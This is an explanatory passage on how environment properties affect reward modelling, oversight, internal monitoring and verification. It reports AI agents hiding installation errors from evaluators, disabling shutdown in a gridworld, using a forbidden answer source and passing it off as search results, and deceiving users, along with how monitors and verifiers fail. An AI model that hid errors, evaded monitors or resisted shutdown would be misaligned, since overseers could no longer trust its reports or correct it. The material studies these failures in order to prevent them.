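# How Environment Properties Change Which Alignment Techniques Work

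## What do alignment techniques assume about the environment?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them want. Its methods include reward modelling, which turns people's judgements into a training signal; human oversight, in which a person can approve, correct or stop a system while it works; monitoring of a model's internals, which checks the numbers inside a neural network for signs of trouble; and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system stays within given limits. All four depend on the environment, meaning everything outside the system that its actions can affect, such as a patient's body or a company's code. For example, a person who approves every action can keep good control of an agent that acts ten times a day in plain view, but can do little about one that acts every second and whose effects show up a week later.

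*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), one of the field's early technical papers, illustrated its list of problems with an office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for an office free of messes, the robot might disable its own vision so that it sees none. This is reward hacking, in which the robot maximises the reward as written but defeats its purpose. If the robot has to ask people whether an object is rubbish, it can ask only occasionally and must otherwise act on limited information. Cleaning strategies learned in an office might also be dangerous on a factory floor. In each case the problem depends on a fact about the environment, such as how rarely people can answer or which building the robot is in.

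### Decision processes

Researchers usually describe an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the classic definition: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R$ that scores each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and a horizon $H$, the number of steps, settle how much the future counts. The agent needs a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

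$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The agent sees the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. A good policy collects as much reward as it can on average, with later reward counting for less. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

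A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps all of this and puts an observation function $O$ between the agent and the state:

$$o_t\sim O(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},o_t).$$

The world works as before, but the agent gets only partial or noisy observations of it and has to act on its history of observations and actions.

The agent can condense that record into a belief, a probability distribution $b$ over what the hidden state might be. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

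$$b'(s')\ \propto\ O(o\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four cells. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of those three. A move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west. After one move east without reaching the goal, the agent's probabilities for cells one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent has worked out that it is probably at the east end, even though every cell it has seen looks the same. It could do this only because it had the right $T$ and $O$. Even with these, the method scales badly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes computing the belief and the best policy as "wildly intractable" in general, and practical systems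 approximate them.

### An insulin controller and a coding agent

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages health over the long run, and too much can quickly cause coma or death. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to dose insulin for 30 simulated patients. The simulator tracks each patient's body with 13 numbers. The controller receives neither these numbers nor any information about meals. It gets a noisy glucose reading every five minutes and keeps the last four hours of readings and doses, 48 of each. Its action is a dose, which can be any non-negative real number.

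The reward is the negative of a medical risk score that rates glucose levels of 70 and 280 mg/dL as equally bad. A run ends when the patient's glucose reaches a dangerous extreme, and since every reward is negative, ending the run quickly would give the highest return. Fox and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 100,000 for ending that way. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) later used the same environment to study badly chosen rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*.

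*Impact of structure and formulation changes on the function of insulin products* (Yang, Shahinozzaman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common rapid-acting insulins lispro and aspart start to work after roughly 15 to 22 minutes, peak at one to three hours and last about three to six. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes will therefore make 36 to 72 more decisions while a dose is still acting. If it reacts to high glucose without accounting for insulin from earlier doses, it will give too much. Wang and Gu (2024), in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much insulin remains by assuming that its concentration decays exponentially. This makes the problem an ordinary MDP again, as long as the decay curve fits the patient.

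Suppose, finally, that the patient's physiology drifts, so that the same dose lowers glucose less this month than last. This drift is added for illustration; in Fox and colleagues' set-up, the randomness comes from the meals and the sensor. Simulators differ in whether they include such changes. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* describes version 3.2 of the widely used UVA/Padova simulator as leaving out the daily rhythm in how strongly the body responds to insulin. The virtual patients in *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* have such a rhythm, and a random factor shifts it every day, by up to 40% in either direction about 95% of the time. *Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas* adds illnesses of up to five days that sharply change the response and are not reported to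 the algorithm.

The language-model counterpart is a coding agent, a model that reads a description of a software fault, opens files, runs commands and edits the code until it submits a fix. The state includes everything on the machine and whatever the user has in mind. The observation is the text each command returns. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formalises such tasks as POMDPs with a single reward, given at the end for success. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

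Preference training for chat models has a much simpler formal setting. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe it as an MDP with a horizon of one, in which the prompt is the whole state, the response is the only action, and the run then ends. This environment has no hidden state, no changes over time, and no delayed consequences. The formalism makes chat look simpler than it is, because a prompt seldom contains everything about a user's situation that determines whether an answer is good. Still, it shows how much a coding agent's setting differs from the one in which developers first applied these methods to language models.

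### Four properties of environments

*Partial observability* means that at least one relevant party does not see the full state. In the POMDP literature, that party is the agent. Alignment adds two more. An evaluator is a person or model whose judgements serve as training feedback. An overseer is a person who can approve, correct or stop the agent while it acts. Any of the three may see things that the others don't. The insulin controller receives no data about lunch. The patient, as overseer, knows about lunch but not how much insulin is in their blood. A clinician who evaluates yesterday's glucose chart can see what followed each dose but may have no record of what the patient ate. A coding agent often sees more than its evaluator does. It may have read forty files, while the evaluator looks at the final patch and a list of passed tests.

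Giving one party better information may not help another. A better glucose sensor helps the controller, but the clinician still doesn't know about the patient's meals. More data can't always make up for missing information either, as a theorem by Zhang shows. For example, suppose that a hidden fault is present half the time, that a coding agent restarts a server exactly when the fault is present, and that the task always succeeds. The logs are equally consistent with restarting raising the success rate by 50 percentage points on average and with restarting lowering it by the same amount. Someone who has only the transcripts cannot tell whether restarting helps or harms, however many transcripts there are.

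*Nonstationarity* means that something changes over time, and it matters whether that is the dynamics, the inputs, or people's preferences. The dynamics change when $T$ itself changes, as with the drifting patient or a software library whose new version behaves differently. The inputs change when $T$ stays the same but the agent meets situations that were rare or absent in training, such as glucose levels it seldom encountered or a repository in an unfamiliar programming language. Preferences change when, for example, a patient decides that avoiding low glucose at night matters more than a good average, or a software team comes to prefer small patches to clever ones. New glucose readings can reveal that the patient's body has changed, but not that the patient's preferences have.

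A *continuous action space* is one in which actions are real-valued quantities, such as a dose or the torque on a robot's joint. A planner can in principle try every action in a finite list, and value iteration, the standard planning algorithm that Kaelbling and colleagues set out, loops over them all, which is impossible with real numbers. A designer can divide the range into a finite list of values, and Fox and colleagues first used a method that requires this. They found it impractical to choose a list that covered the range of doses across a day and still left room for exploration, because a large dose at the wrong time is dangerous. They switched to an algorithm that outputs a real number and scaled its output range to each patient.

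Strictly speaking, the coding agent's actions are not continuous, since it picks tokens from a finite vocabulary. It could write too many commands for anyone to check them all, which causes some of the same difficulties. But changing one character in a command can turn a harmless action into a destructive one, whereas a slightly larger dose usually has a slightly larger effect, so results about continuous control apply to language models mostly by analogy.

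The *horizon* is the number of steps over which an agent acts and its actions have consequences. What counts as a step is partly a convention. The coding run above has 64 steps if each turn is a step, or 131,000 if each token is. *Insulin4RL* (2026), which concerns insulin in intensive care, lets the time between decisions vary instead of using a fixed step, because observations in hospital records come at irregular times. The length of a run also differs from the delay between an action and its effect, since a thermostat may run for years even though the effects of each action end within an hour.

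The discount factor also limits how far ahead an agent plans. By the rule of thumb in *Reinforcement Learning*, a factor of $1-1/N$ corresponds to an agent with an expected lifetime of about $N$ steps. Fox and colleagues used 0.99, which gives 100 steps, or a little over eight hours. That is long enough to cover the period when a dose is active. Reward six hours ahead keeps 49% of its weight, while reward a day ahead keeps less than 6%. The long-term damage from high glucose therefore affects the agent's choices only because the risk score penalises high readings when they occur.

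These four properties are a way to organise the evidence, not an established taxonomy, and they overlap. The drifting patient is a nonstationary environment if we describe the drift as a change in $T$. If we instead add the patient's response to insulin to the state, as another hidden number that changes slowly, the same patient becomes a stationary environment with partial observability. The patient's body is the same either way, but the description may affect the choice of method. An engineer using the first description will think of retraining the controller, while one using the second will try to estimate the hidden number. Run length also matters, because a drift that is negligible over a day can have a large effect over a year.

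### Four techniques and what they take for granted

Reward modelling starts from evaluators' judgements, most often comparisons between two outputs or trajectories, and ends with a learned function $\hat r$ that predicts them. In the usual version,

$$P(\tau_1\ \text{preferred to}\ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(\tau_1)-\hat r(\tau_2))}},$$

so that a wider gap in predicted reward means a more confident preference. Developers then train a policy to maximise $\hat r$. This makes $\hat r$ a proxy reward, while the true reward is what the designers want. The two agree only if the evaluators saw what mattered, wanted then what people want now, and judged behaviour similar to what the trained policy goes on to produce.

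In human oversight, a person sees what they can of the agent's situation and proposed action, then approves, corrects or stops the action. This assumes that the person gets good enough information early enough, and that the intervention works. The insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day, so nobody will approve each one. In practice, the patient waits for an alarm and then pauses the pump, which doesn't remove the insulin already under the skin.

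Monitoring of internals scores a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, for some property, such as deception. The common tool is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on labelled examples. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations and turn it into a probability. The accuracy of the labels depends on how well the labellers knew what the model was doing, and the weights remain useful only while the activations in deployment resemble the ones in training. False alarms also accumulate over long runs. A probe that raises a false alarm on 1% of turns will, if the errors are independent, raise at least one in nearly half of all 64-turn runs.

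Formal verification takes a mathematical model of the agent and its environment, together with a property such as "a patient's glucose never falls below 70", and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. One approach computes the reachable set, which is all the states the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on, and checks that none is unsafe. The proof is about the model, so it applies to a real patient only if the model allows for everything that patient's body might do.

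A shield is a related device that blocks or replaces actions it cannot show to be safe. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) places something like a shield between a language model and a simulated insulin pump. Fixed rules cut any dose that would take the estimated insulin in the body above a cap for that patient. They also cancel all insulin beyond the background supply when, for example, glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. Sarkar calls this formal safety verification but offers no proof that glucose stays in a safe range. The rules also rely on an estimate of the insulin in the body and on patient parameters that would become outdated if the patient's physiology changed.

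The table lists what each technique needs to be true of the environment, property by property.

| Technique | Partial observability | Nonstationarity | Continuous actions | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | Evaluators see everything that bears on how good the behaviour was | Earlier judgements still express what people want, about behaviour of a similar kind | Predicted rewards are accurate for actions that fall between or beyond those that evaluators compared | The stretch that evaluators judge is long enough to include the consequences |
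| Human oversight | The overseer sees enough of the state to tell a good action from a bad one | Earlier instructions and corrections still apply | The overseer can judge small differences in amount and name a better value | The overseer can keep up with the number of steps and step in before harm is irreversible |
| Monitoring of internals | Labellers knew the truth about the training examples, and the activations carry the relevant information | Activations in deployment resemble those in the training data | The property shows in the activations even when it comes down to a small change in a number | Scores remain meaningful on longer inputs, and errors do not pile up over many steps |
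| Formal verification | Sensors measure the state, or their error has a known bound | The model's dynamics, with their margins of error, cover the real ones for as long as the guarantee runs | The method can bound the effects of a whole range of actions at once | The bounds stay tight over all the steps, or there is a set of safe states that the system never leaves |

### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, was an early attempt to test safety properties environment by environment. It introduced small worlds of at most ten by ten cells for eight safety problems. The agent can move left, right, up or down, for no more than 100 steps. Each world has a reward, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which expresses what the designers want and is hidden from the agent. Leike and colleagues call a problem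 a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

Several of the worlds each isolate one assumption from the table. In one, the agent must pass a cell that shuts it down half the time, and it can take a detour to a button that disables the shutdown. In another, the agent loses 30 points for taking a forbidden shortcut if a supervisor is present and none otherwise, and it can tell whether the supervisor is there. A third rewards the agent for tomato plants that look watered, and contains a bucket that makes all the plants look watered when it is over the agent's head. A fourth moves the edge of a lava lake by one cell between training and test.

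Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on these worlds. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did badly on the hidden performance function in the specification problems. As they point out, neither algorithm has any built-in mechanism for such problems, so the experiment shows that the problems are real but does not test a remedy.

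The worlds also cover the four properties unevenly. Hidden information and changed surroundings both appear, but the actions are always the same four moves and the runs are short. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, formal verification, scalable oversight and reward learning, which are nearly all the techniques in the table. They considered these important but harder to specify as gridworlds.

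## What does a reward model learn when evaluators see only part of what happened?

The tomato gridworld rewards an agent for plants that look watered. A reward model can create the same incentive, because its training data record how good a run looked to evaluators, who may have seen only a log or a final patch. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed how this partial view affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for training a policy with a reward model. They proved theorems and checked them in simulated environments with a handful of states. Evidence from language models comes from other experiments.

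### Comparisons by an evaluator who sees everything

Theorists usually model the evaluator as Boltzmann-rational. This means that the evaluator's choices follow the formula by which a reward model predicts them, with true returns in place of predicted rewards:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $G(\tau)$ is the true return of trajectory $\tau$, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the choices are. With $\beta=1$, the evaluator picks a trajectory that is better by one point 73% of the time, and one that is better by three points 95% of the time. Solving for the difference in return gives

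$$G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)}{P(\tau_2\succ\tau_1)}.$$

We can therefore calculate the difference between any two trajectories' returns from how often the evaluator prefers one to the other. These differences determine all the returns up to a single unknown constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Lang and colleagues take this result from Skalse and colleagues (2023). The differences don't determine the reward of each state, since different rewards can add up to the same returns, but the choice of policy depends only on the returns.

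The calculation works only because the evaluator makes mistakes. An evaluator who never erred would reveal which of two trajectories is better, but not by how much. Real people are not Boltzmann-rational. Lang and colleagues regard the Boltzmann model as optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those they derive from it.

### Judging from a belief

Now suppose that the evaluator sees a sequence of observations $o=O(\tau)$ instead of the trajectory, while the agent still sees the full state. The evaluator forms a belief $b(\tau'\mid o)$ about which trajectory produced those observations, and compares runs by the return to expect under that belief. A run with trajectory $\tau$ then looks as good as

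$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'} b\big(\tau'\mid O(\tau)\big)\,G(\tau').$$

The evaluator's choices follow the Boltzmann formula with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. A learning algorithm that assumes the evaluator saw everything solves the same equation as before and recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, again up to a constant. The designers want a policy that maximises $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$ over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. Training instead maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$.

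The derivation requires that a given state always produces the same observation. If observations are random, the choice probability is an average over several possible comparisons, and its logarithm no longer gives a simple difference. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also assume that observations depend only on the state, so their analysis doesn't cover assistants that interfere with what an overseer sees. It concerns evaluators' beliefs about what has already happened, whereas *RLHS* (2025) deals with evaluators who mispredict later consequences.

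Trajectories that look the same to evaluators get the same learned return, whatever their true returns. Evaluators cannot always fix this by changing which observations they prefer. Lang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, two of which look identical. One of those two is the best outcome, but the action that aims for it sometimes produces the third outcome instead. If the reward model scores the shared appearance higher, the agent aims for the other outcome with that appearance, which it can reach every time. If the reward model scores the third outcome's appearance higher, the agent aims for the third outcome, so no pattern of preferences leads it to the best action.

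$J_{\text{obs}}$ can differ from $J$ partly because the evaluator doesn't know the policy. An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and how the environment works, and who reasoned perfectly by Bayes' rule, would make the two equal even without observing anything, because they could calculate the policy's expected return directly. In practice, evaluators judge from general expectations about what agents do, and training can move the policy away from those expectations.

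### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe what goes wrong, Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistake about a trajectory into an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^{+}(\tau)=\max\big(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)-G(\tau)\big),\qquad E^{-}(\tau)=\max\big(0,\,G(\tau)-G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big).$$

$\bar E^{+}(\pi)$ and $\bar E^{-}(\pi)$ are the averages of $E^{+}$ and $E^{-}$ over the trajectories that a policy $\pi$ produces. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error $\bar E^{+}$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, meaning that it looks better and evaluators overrate it more. Deception here means the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and the term does not imply that the agent intends anything.

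A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value $J$. Evaluators underestimate it less, but the behavior that corrects their view makes the policy worse overall. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser proving how much work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

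Their main theorem concerns a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$. Compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is non-zero for any trajectory, so $E^{+}-E^{-}=G_{\text{obs}}-G$. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

$$\bar E^{+}(\pi)-\bar E^{-}(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

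Call the policy from training $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ and the truly optimal one $\pi^{*}$. Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better and is worse, the right-hand side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ than for $\pi^{*}$. The left-hand side must be larger too, which we can rearrange as

$$\big[\bar E^{+}(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\bar E^{+}(\pi^{*})\big]+\big[\bar E^{-}(\pi^{*})-\bar E^{-}(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]>0.$$

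At least one bracket must be positive, so either overestimation has gone up in a policy that looks better, or underestimation has gone down in a policy that is worse. The policy therefore meets at least one of the two definitions.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the optimum, and it does not quantify the loss. An auditor also cannot tell a good policy from a bad one just by measuring how far evaluators overrate it. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which evaluators overrate the best policy and another in which evaluators underrate a poor one.

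### A hidden installation error

In the main worked example, which resembles the coding agent case, an agent has to install graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its graphics chips. The evaluator reads only a log. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally or add an instruction that discards any error messages. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points if the log shows the failure and $5+r$ if the agent hides it, where $r$ measures how much the evaluator minds concealment.

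Suppose the log covers the drivers but not CUDA. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let $q$ be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, and $p$ the probability that the installation succeeds. The table shows two cases calculated from these rewards with $r=1$.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value, $p=0.5$ | Apparent value, $p=0.5$, $q=0.5$ | True value, $p=0.1$ | Apparent value, $p=0.1$, $q=0.9$ |
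|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, normal logging is the best policy, but hiding errors looks best to evaluators, so RLHF selects the policy that hides them. This policy shows deceptive inflation, because evaluators overrate it by 1.5 points on average and do not overrate normal logging.

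How suspicious must the evaluator be before hiding stops paying? After a visible failure, the return is $1-5=-4$. After a hidden one, the evaluator expects 1 with probability $1-q$ and $-4-r$ with probability $q$, which averages to $1-q(5+r)$. Hiding pays as long as that is more than $-4$, or

$$q<\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

When the extra penalty for concealment is $r=1$ point, the evaluator must be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure for hiding errors to stop benefiting the agent. This threshold falls to 50% if the penalty is 5 points and 10% if it is 45. It doesn't depend on the chance of success, $p$, because hiding changes what the evaluator sees only when the installation fails. An evaluator who knew that this agent always tried CUDA and hid its errors would set $q$ to 1, and the agent would no longer benefit from hiding them. Lang and colleagues simulated the training for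 many values of $r$ and $q$, with $p$ at one half, and the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicts.

More suspicion does not always help. When the installation has only a 10% chance of success, the best policy is to stop. But the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, so stopping looks very bad. RLHF therefore selects normal logging, and the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points. With these odds, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to select stopping, because hiding errors always looks better. Stopping always produces a silent log, whereas trying to install CUDA with errors hidden produces one only if the installation fails and otherwise displays a success.

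In a companion example, the agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The normal log shows nothing when the NumPy installation succeeds. The agent can skip NumPy, install it normally, or install it with verbose logging, which proves success but produces pages of output that the evaluator doesn't want. Installing it normally is the best choice. If the installation succeeds half the time and verbose output carries a 1-point penalty, the formula gives a threshold of 30%. When the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success, the agent skips NumPy and still gets credit for installing it. Below that threshold, it uses verbose logging. Simulation agreed with the formula here too, except near four parameter settings, where the agent still chose verbose logging.

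The agent may even hide things it did not cause. In another of the paper's examples, it gives up reward to hide that the run began in a bad state, even though the starting state was random.

### What a perfect model of the evaluator leaves open

These failures come partly from an algorithm that wrongly assumes the evaluator saw everything. A better algorithm could take the evaluator's belief $b$ into account and look for a return function that explains the comparisons, given that belief. Lang and colleagues prove how far this can go, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of $b$. The comparisons depend on the return function only through its averages under the evaluator's beliefs. We can therefore add any function $G'$ that every one of these beliefs averages to zero,

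$$\sum_{\tau} b(\tau\mid o)\,G'(\tau)=0\quad\text{for every }o,$$

and the evaluator's choices stay exactly the same. The only other requirement is that $G'$ must itself be a sum of rewards for individual states, since the true return is. The set of all such functions is the ambiguity. The feedback determines the return function up to a constant and a member of this set, and no learning algorithm can narrow it down further without extra assumptions.

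In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. Both successes are really worth 10 points. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the feedback fits any pair of values that averages 10, including 20 for success with errors hidden and 0 for success with normal logging. A policy trained on those values will hide errors. The evaluator would object, but can't express this through feedback because the two successes look identical in the logs.

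In the NumPy example, the evaluator's feedback leaves no ambiguity about returns, even though a silent log could mean either a successful installation or none at all. The evaluator judges a silent log only by the average return of these two possibilities. But the states involved in skipping NumPy also occur in trajectories that the evaluator can identify with certainty. Because a state must have the same reward wherever it occurs, comparisons among those trajectories determine the return from skipping. The average then determines the return from a silent success.

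Lang and colleagues tested the improved algorithm, which models the evaluator's beliefs, on four settings of the two examples. They fitted a reward to a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities and computed the best policy for that reward. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings, and the improved algorithm gave the optimal policy in three.

| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | With beliefs modelled | Best policy |
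|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% success | Skips NumPy | Normal logging | Normal logging |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% success | Verbose logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

The failure in the top row comes from the ambiguity, because the algorithm settled on a reward that fitted the feedback but still favoured hiding. The row below has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. Theory predicts success only in the two NumPy cases.

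Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does. But they also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the evaluator's assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

### Repairs

Assigning a probability to every possible trajectory is impractical outside toy examples, and people don't think that way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead uses features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. Each feature $i$ has a value $w_i$ to the evaluator. The true return is the sum of $w_i f_i(\tau)$ over all features, where $f_i(\tau)$ is how much of feature $i$ is present in the trajectory $\tau$. The evaluator's rating is the sum of $w_i \hat f_i(o)$, where $\hat f_i(o)$ is how much of the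 feature the evaluator believes is present after seeing the observations $o$. If a designer knows $f$ and $\hat f$, the ratings give linear equations for the unknown $w_i$.

Lang and Forré prove that, if nothing is known about the values in advance, these equations determine the return exactly when the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator has believed to be true. Suppose an evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. None of the four ratings then reflects an opinion about security flaws, so a return function that rewards flaws fits the data perfectly. Now suppose the evaluator also rates a fifth block, which is valid but has a security flaw that the evaluator notices. The fifth block's rating minus the rating of the block that the evaluator believed was valid and free of security flaws gives the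 value of a flaw. The designer can now infer the correct return, even though the evaluator is still wrong about one block.

That inference depends on the designer knowing what the evaluator missed, but Lang and Forré prove that a less exact model would do if it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows and has no ambiguity of its own. Meeting the first condition can make the second harder to meet, because a richer model has at least as much ambiguity as the one it replaces. Prior knowledge can help. In their example, an evaluator watches from below as a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button. Assuming that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is removes the ambiguity that would otherwise remain, so the feedback determines the return.

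For real systems, they propose taking the features and beliefs from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but they don't test this experimentally. The proposal draws on interpretability research suggesting that simple linear maps can turn those representations into concepts that people recognise.

Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing expensive judgements based on full views with cheap ones based on partial views, which Mallen and Belrose studied in 2024. In the CUDA example, full views of two successful installations, one with normal logging and one with errors suppressed, would resolve the ambiguity by showing that both are worth the same. But the full views have to include the trajectories that partial views leave ambiguous, and designers may not know which those are. Full views also help little when the evaluator cannot understand them, as with the missed security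 flaw.

The evaluator could also ask the model what happened. If the model answered truthfully, the evaluator could judge nearly as well as someone who saw everything. Researchers call the problem of getting truthful answers eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. Lang and colleagues describe it as unsolved. With this approach, researchers don't need to know the evaluator's beliefs, but they need to find out the model's and translate them into concepts the evaluator uses.

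### Language-model agents scored on outcomes

Evaluators misjudged what they saw well before the theory existed. In a 2017 experiment that Lang and Forré describe, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, and the evaluators rewarded it because they mistook this for a grasp. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, in which a language model altered a file to make a checklist look complete to a simulated evaluator, and another from that year by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

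In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in agents that use tools. They trained three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on scores that depended only on results, not on how the agent got them. In a question-answering task called SearchQA, the agents could search for information but also had access to a source of correct answers that they were forbidden to use. In a role-playing task, the agent played a professional with a bad motive or a past mistake that only it knew about, and a user asked it about the matter.

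The table gives the percentage of cases in which agents used the forbidden source or deceived the user, with the models in the order just given.

| Training | Forbidden source used in SearchQA | Deception in role-playing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 88, 81, 69 |
| Scored on results only | 99.7, 99.9, 100 | 93, 77, 31 |
| With a fixed monitor | 48, 97, 25 | 60, 22, 97 |
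| With a monitor that also learns | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 9, 7 |

In SearchQA, agents that had almost never used the forbidden source came to use it almost every time, as the theory predicts when only the final answer counts. In 5% to 15% of cases, they presented its output as ordinary web search results. The results are less clear in role-playing, where deception rose for one model and fell for the other two (from 69% to 31% for Qwen3-8B), although Li and colleagues write that training drives it to nearly 100% in all tasks. The models were deceptive in role-playing from the start, so outcome-based scoring cannot fully explain their deception there.

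In one proposed fix, a second language model, the monitor, receives the agent's complete trajectory. The monitor accuses the agent of a specific deceptive behaviour, quotes the evidence and explains how it shows deception. A third model, the verifier, checks that the quotations appear in the trajectory and then judges whether they support the accusation. If they do, the agent loses reward and the monitor gains it. The monitor learns faster than the agent, and the verifier stays fixed.

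Most of the improvement came from training the monitor. With a fixed monitor, deception often fell at first and then rose sharply, because a single deceptive answer that went undetected was rewarded, and the agent soon gave such answers habitually. With a monitor that learned, the agents stopped using the forbidden source and answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly by legitimate means. A weaker monitor, with about 3 billion parameters, worked equally well on the 8-billion-parameter agent. By contrast, training agents to find deception in their own reasoning, which is close to asking the model, ended the use of the forbidden source but left the rate of deception in role-playing between 74% and 88%.

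Li and colleagues also prove that the agent and the monitor will both be honest at equilibrium if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains from misjudged results and the verifier's error stays below 50% of the score that a correct accusation earns. In SearchQA, they measured errors of 18% to 49% of that score, depending on the verifier model, so the weakest verifier barely met the second condition. When they removed the check on quotations, the error rose to 101%, and the agents went back to using the forbidden source almost every time.

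This approach needs no model of anyone's beliefs, which Li and colleagues consider an advantage because nobody can specify such beliefs by hand for open-ended tasks. It works by giving the monitor information that the scoring ignored. A monitor reading the full transcript of the CUDA installation would see the instruction that discards error messages, which the evaluator's log doesn't show. A monitor could not help the clinician who evaluates the insulin controller in the same way, because the patient's lunch is missing from both the controller's record and the glucose chart.

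## What happens to a learned reward when preferences or behaviour change?

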